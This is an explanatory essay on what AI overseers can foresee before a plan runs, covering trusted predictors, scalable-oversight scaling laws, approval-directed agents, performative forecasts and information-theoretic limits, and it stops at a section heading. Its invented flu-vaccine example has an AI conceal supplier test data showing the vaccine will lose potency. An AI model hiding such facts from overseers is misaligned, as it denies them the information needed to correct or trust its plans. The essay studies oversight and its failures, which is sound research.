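# Plan failures that no overseer could detect in advance

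## What an overseer can and cannot know before a plan runs

In AI safety research, an overseer is the person, AI system or combination of the two that judges an AI's plan before anyone carries it out. A plan can be any course of action that an AI proposes, such as rewriting a company's software or making a large purchase for a government. The overseer reads the plan, asks questions, perhaps runs some checks, then approves or rejects it.

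When an approved plan goes badly, the cause is often a flaw that a better overseer would have caught. But sometimes the facts that decided the outcome did not yet exist when the overseer approved the plan, and it is much less clear what a better overseer could have done. People who write about AI and prediction disagree about how much this matters and how much a very good forecaster would help.

### Scalable oversight and the trusted predictor

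Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to keep supervision reliable as AI systems become more capable than their unaided supervisors. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of training AI systems adequately with limited human supervision, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the term in roughly the later sense and describes a prominent family of methods that turn oversight into a contest. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a weaker judge picks the winner.

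*Comprehension Audits* notes that no frontier laboratory has documented using such a protocol in production. But developers already hand much of their internal oversight to AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors, warns that human operators may struggle to verify this arrangement. The overseer of a real plan is therefore quite likely to be a combination of people and AI systems.

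Researchers have proposed that oversight include a trusted predictor, a forecasting system whose stated probabilities the overseer has reason to believe are honest and well founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sketches how it would work as a guardrail: another AI proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action leads to harm, and the guardrail can block the action if that probability crosses a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea formally. Its guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it abstains, and withholds the output when the difference (on a logarithmic scale) is too large. "Disinterested" means that training never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its predictions, so it should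 have no incentive to distort them.

### A vaccine order placed in February

Suppose that in February an AI proposes buying a country's entire flu vaccine supply for the coming winter from one supplier. All of it would target strain A, which the AI estimates has a 70% chance of being the strain that spreads, rather than strain B. An overseer has to approve or refuse the plan.

The plan can fail in two ways. Strain B may spread instead, which nobody can know in February, or the supplier's vaccine may lose its potency in storage. The AI has learned from the supplier's test data that the vaccine will lose its potency, but has not said so.

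The example is invented and simplified, but it follows the real schedule for choosing flu vaccine strains. The World Health Organization (WHO) convenes experts every February to recommend strains for the northern winter, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes in *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine*. Actual vaccines include one strain for each of three virus groups. Strains are chosen this early because production, regulatory approval and distribution take six to eight months, according to CDC training slides.

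Something close to the strain failure happened in 2025. Over the summer, after experts chose the vaccine strain in February, the H3N2 virus picked up seven new mutations, as an infectious disease consultant explained in Gavi's *Everything you need to know about 'subclade K' flu*. Dapat, Peck and colleagues (2025), in *Extended influenza seasons in Australia and New Zealand in 2025*, trace the first recorded sequence of this variant, subclade K, to New York on 23 June. They tested 205 Australian samples of it against ferret antibodies to the vaccine strain. In 204 of them, the antibodies reacted at least eight times more weakly than they did to the vaccine strain. A year after the original choice, subclade K existed and the experts could pick a virus from it. In *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), WHO named A/Darwin/1415/2025, which Dapat and colleagues classify as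 subclade K, for cell-based vaccines.

A vaccine for the wrong strain is only a partial failure, so the real outcome was better than the one in the example. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* puts the mismatched vaccine's effectiveness across all ages at 25–45%, similar to other seasons.

The potency failure also has a precedent. In February 2010 the manufacturer Sanofi Pasteur recalled unused pandemic flu vaccine from lots totalling about 1.3 million distributed doses, after routine testing showed that the potency of some syringes had dropped below specification since shipping. Every lot had passed its tests before release, according to CDC's *Non-Safety-Related Voluntary Recall Of Sanofi Pasteur 2009 H1N1 Flu Vaccine* (2010). The AI in the example differs from Sanofi in not reporting what it found, which makes its case a different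 problem from the strain.

### Two views of what better oversight could catch

One view holds that some failures will escape every overseer, however capable, because the outcome depends on future facts that nothing observable settles at the time of the decision. The opposing view holds that, with a strong enough trusted predictor, an overseer could foresee anything a plan will do.

Each view has a strong form that few authors defend. The strong form of the first is that once an outcome depends on the open future, improving the overseer makes no difference. If that were true, a virologist could forecast next winter's flu no better than a coin toss. The strong form of the opposing view requires something like the intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814, which would know every force and position in nature and for which nothing would be uncertain. Laplace himself thought the human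 mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) quotes Laplace and answers him with a moderate version of the first view. The answer rests on chaos, the property of some physical systems that small uncertainties grow exponentially with time. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision, a figure cited in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely therefore lets a forecaster follow the ball for only log 1000 ÷ log 5 more collisions, or a little over four. Greater intelligence cannot remove this limit, because some uncertainty about the starting point always remains. Heninger and Johnson note that in simpler chaotic systems a forecaster can still get the statistics right when the particular outcome is unpredictable.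 They also concede that unpredictability is harder to prove for messy real systems, and influenza is certainly one of those.

Their critics mostly accept the limit but dispute its importance. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that chaos would constrain what a superintelligence could do but would not stop it from outsmarting people. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that people should not ask a trustworthy oracle to predict the unpredictable, but should ask it for plans that do not depend on such predictions. For the vaccine, that might mean ordering some of each strain. This is a good reply when such a plan exists and costs little, which is not always the case.

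Bengio and colleagues hold the moderate form of the predictor view. Their predictor is meant to anticipate what one reasonably can from the available information, and their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to missing data. The moderate camps therefore agree that some uncertainty will remain with any predictor, but they disagree about how much will remain and whether it matters for the plans that overseers actually have to judge.

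### "Will fail" and "might fail"

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the word "detect", which can mean recognizing that a plan will fail or that it might. If strain B's rise depends on mutations that have not happened yet, a predictor in February can detect only that the plan might fail and estimate how likely that is.

An overseer can use an estimate of how likely a plan is to fail, but knowing only that it might fail is almost useless, since that is true of every plan. A 30% chance of the wrong strain may justify the expense of a second order, while a 2% chance probably does not.

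The parent group of influenza subclade K, J.2.4, was already on record in 2024. Antibodies to one virus from that group still worked well against subclade K, and only 7 of the 205 samples showed the eightfold drop. A forecaster in February 2025 therefore had some reason to wonder about the descendants of J.2.4. How much reason is debatable, because J.2.4 viruses were still few even early in the 2025 Australian season. Giving subclade K a modest probability seems defensible both in hindsight and on the evidence available that February, but forecasting it confidently does not.

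The same distinction separates a bad outcome from a bad decision. Suppose 30% was the best estimate anyone could make from the evidence available in February, and strain A was the better bet at those odds. An overseer who approved the plan made a good decision and was unlucky if strain B spread. Not asking for the supplier's storage data would be a bad decision, even if the vaccine held up.

All this assumes that a stated probability can be checked. The usual test is calibration: about 70% of the events to which a forecaster gives a 70% probability should happen. Testing this requires a long record of forecasts, because a 70% forecast for one winter is compatible with either result.

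Calibration is not enough either. If strain A is dominant in half of all years over the decades, a forecaster who gives it a 50% chance every February without looking at any virus samples is perfectly calibrated but no help. A useful predictor has to move its probabilities away from the historical average when the evidence warrants it, and still be right as often as it says.

### Capability and information

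The claim that a failure is undetectable "regardless of the overseer's capability" means little without specifying the overseer's information set, which is everything it is allowed to know. In February, that set might contain every flu sequence recorded so far, the supplier's brochure and the text of the plan. Every forecaster has to work from that material, so the best possible forecast is the probability that strain B spreads given exactly this evidence. A more capable overseer can get closer to that forecast, but no overseer can improve on it without more information.

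Bengio and colleagues make the same separation in their mathematics, distinguishing the predictor's actual output, the ideal probabilities given its data, and the true process that generates events in the world. More computing power moves the output towards the ideal probabilities, but doesn't move those probabilities towards the true process. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information to identify the relevant hazards, even with the ideal probabilities.

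Arguments about limits on prediction often confuse a shortage of information with limits that hold for any computer. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* asserts severe limits for computers "of any level of power", but the first obstacle it lists is missing data, for example about North Korea. That is a shortage of information, since someone in Pyongyang with an ordinary laptop may know the answer.

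Research on scalable oversight tends to vary how capable the overseer and the overseen system are. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model the chance of successful oversight as a function of both capabilities. They had language models play a "Guard" against a "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale from chess. A Guard rated *d* points below its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), so a gap of 400 points leaves it about one chance in eleven. They then calculated whether a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, would do better. In their numerical examples, such chains succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

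Those figures are sobering, but they concern flaws that already exist. In the party game Mafia, one of the four games tested, the culprit has a secret role from the start, and a more capable Guard can work out who it is. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a similar concern about AI safety research, where people may approve work that is already wrong, since approval does not show correctness.

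The vaccine plan needs both quantities. Even a fairly ordinary overseer will spot the potency problem if given the supplier's test data. No equivalent data exist for the strain. The United States alone sequences around 11,800 flu viruses a year, from its own and other countries, but sequencing in February cannot record a mutation that first occurs in May.

Capability and information are not fully separate, because a capable overseer can gather more information. It can order a storage test, or ask for more samples from a region where a variant is growing. One LessWrong commenter makes this point against Heninger and Johnson, arguing that some conceptions of superintelligence include a superior ability to collect data. Anyone who claims that a failure is undetectable at every level of capability must therefore say whether the overseer can investigate first or has to rely on the information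 it already has.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early statement of the issue in 2014. He described an agent, Arthur, that estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called such agents approval-directed, in contrast with agents that pursue a goal of their own. He hoped they would fail more gently, because Hugh could notice and correct Arthur's misjudgments.

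Christiano acknowledged that his proposed agent, Arthur, would miss some good actions, because it acts only when an action looks good to both itself and its overseer, Hugh. An optimal agent may do things whose consequences Hugh would welcome but cannot anticipate. In chess, for example, it should play good moves even when Hugh cannot recognise them as good. As a remedy, Christiano proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening them together.

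He also noticed that ratings can go wrong when the overseer knows more than the agent. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives despite the 1% chance of disaster. This scheme favors the action most likely to be best, no matter how bad the outcome would be if it isn't. An overseer who approved the vaccine order only because strain A was more likely would make the same mistake.

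The chess example applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Both players see the whole board, so if Hugh fails to appreciate a strong move, Hugh lacks skill, and a stronger Hugh would appreciate it. With the flu strain, a stronger Hugh could do no better than the best forecast that February's evidence allows. Arthur has the same limit, because a mutation that has not happened yet cannot be anyone's reason for choosing a strain. If Arthur has a good reason to prefer strain A that Hugh lacks, then Arthur reasons better than Hugh or has seen something Hugh has not, and a better overseer could in principle share either advantage.

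An AI that was rewarded for results during training may have learned habits that work for reasons it does not represent anywhere, in which case it cannot tell Hugh why they work. People disagree about whether to train AI systems this way.

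## Sorting the unknown facts a plan depends on

An overseer who receives the vaccine plan in February lacks many facts, and no single remedy supplies them all. A phone call to the supplier would settle one of them, while others will stay open until winter whatever anyone does. The overseer can sort them by listing every fact on which the outcome turns and asking four questions about each:

1. Is it settled now, meaning that something an overseer could in principle observe today already fixes it?
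2. Does anyone know it?
3. Could the overseer find it out, or compute it, before the deadline?
4. Does it depend on choices or events still to come?

For the vaccine plan, the answers look roughly like this:

| Fact | Settled now? | Does anyone know it? | Could the overseer learn it in time? | Depends on later events or choices? | What would remove the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the vaccine loses its potency in storage | Yes | Yes, the AI | Yes | Hardly | Asking for the test data, or a new test |
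| How common strain B already is in regions that send few samples | Yes | No | Partly | No | More measurement |
| Which delivery route to the clinics is shortest | Yes | No | If the calculation finishes | No | More computing, or a better method |
| Which mutations arise and spread by winter | No | No | No | Yes | Waiting |
| Whether a laboratory finds a faster way to make vaccine by summer | No | No | Rarely | Yes | Waiting, or finding it first |
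| How many people get vaccinated | No | No | Roughly, from surveys | Yes, including reactions to the plan | Waiting |

A fact that gets a "no" to the first question is an unresolved future fact.

Some facts have to be split across rows. The vaccine's potency depends partly on a present fact, how fast it decays, which its chemistry largely fixes. But a power cut at the warehouse in October could also ruin the vaccine, and the supplier's test data have no bearing on that. The overseer should list the power cut separately, or it may assume that good test data cover both risks.

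### What would remove each unknown

Some of the missing facts already exist. Strain B has some frequency in February in regions that send few samples, and more sequencing would reveal it. Skill helps here mainly in choosing where to measure. When somebody already knows the fact, as the AI knows about the potency, asking takes less work than measuring, if the answer is honest.

The overseer can work out other facts from data it already has, but only with a long calculation. Suppose a truck has to visit 20 clinics and the overseer wants the shortest route. There are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, so a computer that checks a billion of them a second would need 77 years. A well-known method that stores the best partial route for each set of clinics needs only around 400 million steps, which takes seconds. A better method can therefore make up for a much slower computer, while waiting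 for winter would not help. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the example of someone who learns the product of two huge prime numbers. That person has all the information that identifies the two primes, but may have no way to work them out.

Facts about future events are harder to learn, especially when small causes can have large effects. A flu mutation starts as a copying error in one infected person, and whether it spreads may depend on whether that person takes a crowded train the next day. In *The Open Universe*, the philosopher Karl Popper asked how accurately one must know the present to forecast the future to a chosen accuracy. He concluded that the question has no answer, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large one later. The London Review of Books' review of the book agrees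 with him. Over a short horizon, the conclusion is too strong. In the pinball example, one can work out the precision needed to predict each further collision, although it soon becomes absurdly high. Better measurement lets an overseer predict a little further ahead, but the overseer has to wait to find out what happens after that.

If an outcome depends on quantum chance, even perfect measurement might not make it predictable. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven gives the example of a person who lets a quantum device make a choice. He calls such a device unpredictable in principle, on what he judged the best-supported view of quantum theory. An overseer can judge the vaccine plan without deciding whether flu mutations involve quantum chance, because it can't get the molecular details in February either way.

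Anyone who could predict the full content of a discovery would already have made it, but an overseer can still estimate how likely someone is to find a faster production method by summer. The way to resolve the remaining uncertainty depends on what is delaying the discovery. If existing data already imply it, a more capable overseer might make the discovery first, since, as Scriven notes, a new insight can improve predictions without any new data. The overseer has to wait for new results if the discovery requires, for example, a six-month trial.

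People's reactions to a plan are also in the future, and the overseer helps cause them. A survey in February can show how many people intend to get vaccinated, but some of them will change their minds after hearing what the government ordered and why.

### Why more overseers would not settle the strain

If one overseer cannot tell which strain will spread, it seems natural to ask several with different expertise. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) provides the tools to work out when this helps. Mahran describes an observer by its partition, which divides all possible situations into groups whose members the observer cannot tell apart. Anything the observer computes from its perceptions must then be the same for every situation in a group. Let *P*(*s*) be what the observer perceives in situation *s*, and let its verdict be *f*(*s*) = *g*(*P*(*s*)). If *P*(*s*) = *P*(*s*′), then *f*(*s*)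 = *f*(*s*′), because *g* receives the same input both times.

Mahran uses this lemma to study what tests can reveal about an AI model's abilities. Mahran does not apply it to forecasts, but doing so only requires treating each "situation" as a complete history of the world, including its future. An observer in February perceives only what has reached it by then. Two histories with the same observable present but different winters therefore fall into the same group, and the observer has to give the same verdict in both.

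A simplified vaccine plan has four possible outcomes, because the vaccine may keep or lose its potency and either strain A or strain B may spread that winter. An overseer who has read only the plan cannot tell which of the four will occur. The overseer can learn from the supplier's test data whether the vaccine keeps its potency, which leaves two possible outcomes, but no evidence available in February can establish which strain will spread.

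Pooling observers does not change this. In the pooled partition, which Mahran calls the join, two situations share a group exactly when every observer groups them together. Every observer in February groups the A winter with the B winter, so a hundred virologists with all the world's flu data can't tell them apart any better than one can. Mahran also proves that an extra observer sharpens the pooled partition only if that observer separates a pair of situations that all the others group together. A laboratory with samples from a neglected region may do that. A second committee reading the same database may reason better about the data, but it will not separate any new pairs.

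The verdict can be a probability, such as 70% for strain A, as long as it is the same in both winters. The lemma also applies to random guessing. An overseer that tosses a coin will sometimes name the right strain, but it is no more likely to name strain B in the B winter than in the A winter.

The partition doesn't account for how much computation it takes to reach a conclusion. Two primes are the same in every history where an overseer sees their product, so the partition treats them as available even if no computer could find them. Each fact in the table can therefore be tested by checking whether it is the same in every history in a group. If it is, skill or computing could in principle extract it from what the overseer has. If it varies, the overseer needs an observation that splits the group, and for an unresolved future fact no such observation exists before the deadline.

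The lemma cannot prove that there are two histories with the same observable present and different winters. That is an assumption about the world, and determinism seems to cast doubt on it.

### Determinism and predictors inside the world

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, two histories that match completely in February also match in winter. Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence that sees that complete state, would never confuse an A winter with a B winter. But the objection works only if an overseer could see as much as the demon. If no overseer could, the two histories can differ in February in a detail that no overseer could observe, such as the position of a few molecules in an infected person's lungs.

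In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) call the demon's ability external predictability, because the demon looks at the world from outside. Embedded predictability would require something inside the world, such as a person or a computer, to predict everything that happens there. They hold that determinism implies external predictability but not embedded predictability. Several authors have argued that determinism doesn't imply this second kind, but their arguments prove rather different things.

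Rummens and Cuypers summarize three arguments that Popper made in 1950. In two of them, Popper essentially argues that a physical predictor cannot describe its own describing or hold enough information about itself. In the third, he uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain mathematical question about the consistency of its own information. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could make the computer return an error message for such questions, which would be perfectly predictable. They add that Popper himself seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing. Even if the arguments succeed, they limit only what a predictor can know about its own future, so they don't apply to influenza unless the predictor helps to determine how the flu spreads.

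Wolpert's theorems, first published in *Physical limits of inference* (2007), show that for any device that answers yes-or-no questions, there is some question it cannot answer correctly. Suppose someone asks the device at ten in the morning, "At noon, will it be true that your answer at eleven was no?" If the device answers yes, the correct answer was no. If it answers no, the correct answer was yes. A second device might answer that question correctly, but the two together make up a larger device, and there is some other question that the larger device cannot answer correctly.

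Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict the other correctly if the way one is set up does not restrict how the other can be set up. For example, suppose Bob must answer whether Alice will say yes, and Alice must answer whether Bob will say no. They cannot both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice only if they differ.

The proofs assume neither chaos nor quantum mechanics, and they cover devices with unlimited computing power. But the questions they use are about the devices' own answers. The first theorem holds even for a device that answers after the event, so the difficulty isn't really about the future. Wolpert accepts that some other device might answer any given question of this sort. He concludes that Laplace was wrong "in a limited sense", which seems fair. No intelligence inside the world could be certain of predicting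 everything, but the theorems don't rule out a device that predicts next winter's strain.

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, comes closer to the case of the flu. She argues that a list of past events, however long, determines a later event under the laws of nature only if the list is complete, because something missing from it could always interfere. Nobody inside the world can check that the list is complete. For example, a cosmic ray that will hit Earth in May is still about three light-months away in February, and no instrument here can have registered it, because under relativity no signal travels faster than light.

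Ismael's argument is compatible with determinism, because the complete state of the world may still determine everything. It is also compatible with the partition argument's assumption that two lawful histories can agree on everything anyone could observe in February and still differ by winter. Cosmic rays hardly matter for a real overseer, because the countless flu viruses that nobody sequences are enough to leave the strain uncertain. How much uncertainty they leave is a separate question.

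### People who want to defeat a forecast

People, unlike viruses, sometimes try to prove forecasters wrong. An attacker who learns where the defenders expect him will go somewhere else. The simplest way to be unpredictable is to choose at random. In one of Scriven's examples, an attacker picks one of two cities, and the defenders have a 75% chance of stopping the attack if they have put all their missiles at the right one. If the attacker chooses at random, their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. If he adds three more cities to his list, it drops to 0.2 × 0.75, or 15%.

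Scriven's main argument is more ambitious and doesn't rely on randomness. A predictor tries to infer what a chooser will do. The chooser cares more about falsifying the prediction than about which option he gets. He also knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If this information implied that he would pick option A, he would work that out and pick something else. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, since new knowledge may make the old choice predictable, but once the chooser has that knowledge too, his choice is unpredictable again.

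In 1966 the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the argument depends on the hidden premise that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. The predictor needs enough computing power to finish predicting a chooser who is busy duplicating the predictor's calculation, and the chooser needs enough to finish duplicating it. There may be no way for both to have enough at once. If each has to do more calculation than the other, for example, at most one of them can finish. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction comes true. If the predictor can't finish, it fails for lack of computing power, which a bigger computer could in principle fix.

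Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it. But they deny that Scriven has found a chooser who would defeat every predictor, and only such a chooser would be unpredictable in any deep sense. They also consider a chooser who can calculate without limit. If the predictor can do so too, neither can ever stop, unless the hidden premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson do not accept that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

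Rummens and Cuypers restore the stronger conclusion by changing the setup. Their predictor has to reveal its prediction at a fixed time, and the chooser then does the opposite. The chooser no longer has to duplicate anyone's reasoning, so neither side's computing power matters. Ismael describes a simple box that does the same thing, flashing green when someone feeds it the prediction "red" and red when the prediction is "green". The box can be fully deterministic, yet no prediction that anyone feeds it will come true.

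The predictor in this story can still know what the box will do. Suppose it always says "red" when it cannot find a prediction that would come true. It then knows that the box will flash green, but saying so would make that false. The limit is on what a predictor can truthfully announce, so a predictor can avoid it by keeping its forecast private.

A forecast is hard to keep secret because decisions based on it can reveal it. In another of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the agent expects another accident and may start to drive more carefully. Similarly, an overseer that hides its flu forecast but orders only strain A vaccine reveals which strain it expects.

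### Forecasts that change what they predict

Forecasts made in February probably have very little effect on which strain spreads, but they may have a large effect on how many people get vaccinated and how many fall ill. Researchers call a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts performativity. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road and so fills it with drivers.

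In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that published economic forecasts could not work because people would react to them. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, showed that a public forecast can take these reactions into account and still come true. This is possible if the reactions are continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

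Let the forecast *p* and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let *R*(*p*) be the outcome that follows when someone publishes *p*. The forecast is correct if *R*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *R*. The outcome cannot be below the forecast when *p* is 0, or above it when *p* is 1. If *R* is continuous, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one value of *p*.

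Suppose that 30% of the population would catch the flu if the government forecast no illness, and that each percentage point in the forecast leads enough people to get vaccinated to reduce illness by half a point. The illness rate after a forecast of *p* is then *R*(*p*) = 0.30 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 30% would prove wrong because it would reduce illness to 15%, but a forecast of 20% would be correct.

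The government's response could also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose that it launches a mass vaccination campaign whenever the published forecast is 20% or more, and that 10% of people fall ill with the campaign and 25% without it. Every forecast below 20% is then too low and every forecast of 20% or more is too high, so no public forecast can be correct.

Scriven objected to Simon's result that a jump is quite plausible in a two-way election when the forecast crosses 50%, since some people will switch their vote as soon as a different candidate seems likely to win. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a further difficulty in a model of economic exchange. A statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

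The fixed-point result also shows a gap in one of Scriven's claims. He held that his chooser could falsify forecasts of probabilities as easily as forecasts of single choices. If the forecast is that he will choose from a given half of the options *r*% of the time, he does so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But this rule is continuous, so some forecast must come true, and here it is 50%. The chooser can avoid this only by using a rule that jumps. The predictor gains little from the 50% forecast, because it would have made the same forecast if it had known nothing.

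A forecaster can partly get around jumps by randomizing. In the campaign example, if it publishes 19.9% in a random two-thirds of winters and 20% in the rest, average illness is two-thirds of 25% plus one-third of 10%, which is 20%. The forecasts are then well calibrated over many winters when both are rounded to 20%. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can efficiently learn randomized forecasts that pass calibration tests, however abruptly people react, as long as the outcomes stay within known bounds.

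Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. This is true of the example, where the published figure is always about 20% while actual illness is always 25% or 10%. Learning also takes many trials, because the error in his guarantee shrinks with the square root of their number. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, which is a problem for an event that happens once a year.

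Even when a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model this requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how much people will believe the forecast. In the continuous flu example, suppose people are more sceptical, and each point in the forecast reduces illness by only a quarter of a point. The correct forecast is then 24% instead of 20%. An overseer can learn something about trust from surveys and past winters, but a new kind of plan may have no past cases to learn from.

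Reactions can also pull an outcome towards the forecast. In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this pull as a weighted average. If an event would have had probability *p* without a forecast and the forecaster announces *q*, its probability becomes α*q* + (1 − α)*p*, where α measures how strongly people react. For example, hospitals can cause a vaccine shortage by hoarding doses. If *p* is 60% and α is 0.8, announcing 60% leaves the probability of a shortage at 60%, while announcing 100% raises it to 92%.

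A forecaster rewarded for accuracy would score better by announcing a 100% chance of a shortage than a 60% chance, because the higher forecast makes the shortage more likely and therefore easier to predict. Under the common quadratic score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the shortage happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average penalty is 0.24 for announcing 60% and 0.08 for announcing 100%.

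The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, provided their forecasts do not affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this no longer holds when forecasts do affect events. Under fairly mild assumptions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point (a forecast that matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made), even when one exists. An overseer who wants honest forecasts of how people will react to a plan therefore cannot just reward accuracy. The disinterested training that Bengio and colleagues propose is meant to avoid this problem.

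## Measuring how much uncertainty a better forecaster could remove

Nobody can know in February which strain will spread, but some forecasters will predict it better than others. Part of a forecaster's expected error is a skill gap, which a better forecaster with the same information would avoid. The rest is irreducible uncertainty, which even the best possible forecaster with that information would face. Information theory measures both in the same unit.

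### Log loss and its two parts

Log loss penalizes a forecaster by −log₂ *q* bits, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the winning strain 50% loses 1 bit, one who gave it 80% loses 0.32 bits, and one who gave it 1% loses 6.64 bits. Like the quadratic score, log loss is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the best possible forecast from February's evidence gives strain A a probability of *p*, and some forecaster announces *q* instead. Strain A then spreads with probability *p*, so the forecaster's expected loss is

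−*p* log₂ *q* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *q*).

This equals *H* + *D*, where

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*D* = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

*H* is the entropy, the expected loss of a forecaster who announces *p*. It does not contain *q*, so changing the forecaster cannot change it. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the announced forecast, *q*, is from the best one, *p*. It is zero if *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, because the logarithm curves downwards and so the average of log(*q*/*p*) is at most the logarithm of the average of *q*/*p*, which is log 1, or zero.

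February's evidence differs from year to year, so the last step is to average both parts over all possible evidence. The average of *H* is the conditional entropy, which is the irreducible part of the loss. The average of *D* is the skill gap, which includes any loss from limited computing power because the best possible forecast is the one that unlimited calculation would reach.

*Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) builds on this split, a standard result, and defines forecastability as the most any forecaster can gain from an information set, compared with someone who knows only the historical average. It equals the entropy before seeing the information minus the conditional entropy afterwards. A more complex model can close the skill gap, but only more information can lower the floor. *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) advises forecasters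 close to the floor to look for new data, forecast less far ahead or change the question rather than keep refining the model.

Discarding information can raise the floor but cannot lower it. An overseer who reads a two-page brief instead of the virus sequences therefore has a higher floor, unless the brief preserves everything relevant to the strain.

The split needs fairly weak assumptions. The expected losses must be finite, so a forecaster cannot give a 0% chance of spreading to a strain that might spread. Each outcome must have a true probability given the evidence, and the forecast must not change that probability, which rules out the self-defeating forecasts of the previous section. The exact equality holds only for log loss, and for other scores Catt gives inequalities, which may be loose.

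Catt treats forecastability as depending only on how far ahead the forecast looks. This also assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical pattern stays the same over time. If that pattern changes, for example because a new kind of vaccine alters which strains do well, estimates from earlier decades may no longer apply.

Distant values are sometimes easier to forecast than nearer ones. Catt gives the example of a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern and a forecaster who sees only the current value. That value provides about 0.2 bits of information about the value one month ahead, almost none about the value six months ahead, and 0.7 bits about the value twelve months ahead. The later effects of a plan are therefore not always harder for an overseer to foresee than the earlier ones.

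### What skill is worth for the strain forecast

Suppose that each strain has spread in half of all past winters, and that the best reading of February's evidence always raises the forecast for one strain to 80%. (The AI in the original plan reached only 70%.) A forecaster who ignores the evidence loses 1 bit every year. The best forecaster loses 0.322 bits in four winters out of five and 2.322 bits in the fifth, an average of 0.722. Skill can therefore reduce the average loss by at most 0.278 bits a year.

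| Probability given to the favoured strain | Irreducible loss (bits) | Skill gap (bits) | Expected loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.722 | 0.278 | 1.000 |
| 60% | 0.722 | 0.132 | 0.854 |
| 80% | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 |
| 95% | 0.722 | 0.202 | 0.924 |
| 99% | 0.722 | 0.618 | 1.340 |

The forecaster who says 60% is underconfident and gets just over half of the available gain. The one who says 99% favours the right strain as often as the best forecaster does, but has a higher expected loss than someone who says 50% every year.

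A gain of 0.278 bits reduces wrong picks from one winter in two to one in five. How much that matters depends on how much harm a wrong pick does. Rereading the same evidence will not reduce the best forecaster's remaining errors, but new samples might. If they moved the best forecast to 90%, the floor would drop to 0.469 bits and wrong picks to one winter in ten.

The 80% in this example is made up. For a real plan, someone has to estimate how much the evidence could reveal. Weather forecasters have worked on that problem for longer than almost anyone.

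### How chaos limits foresight

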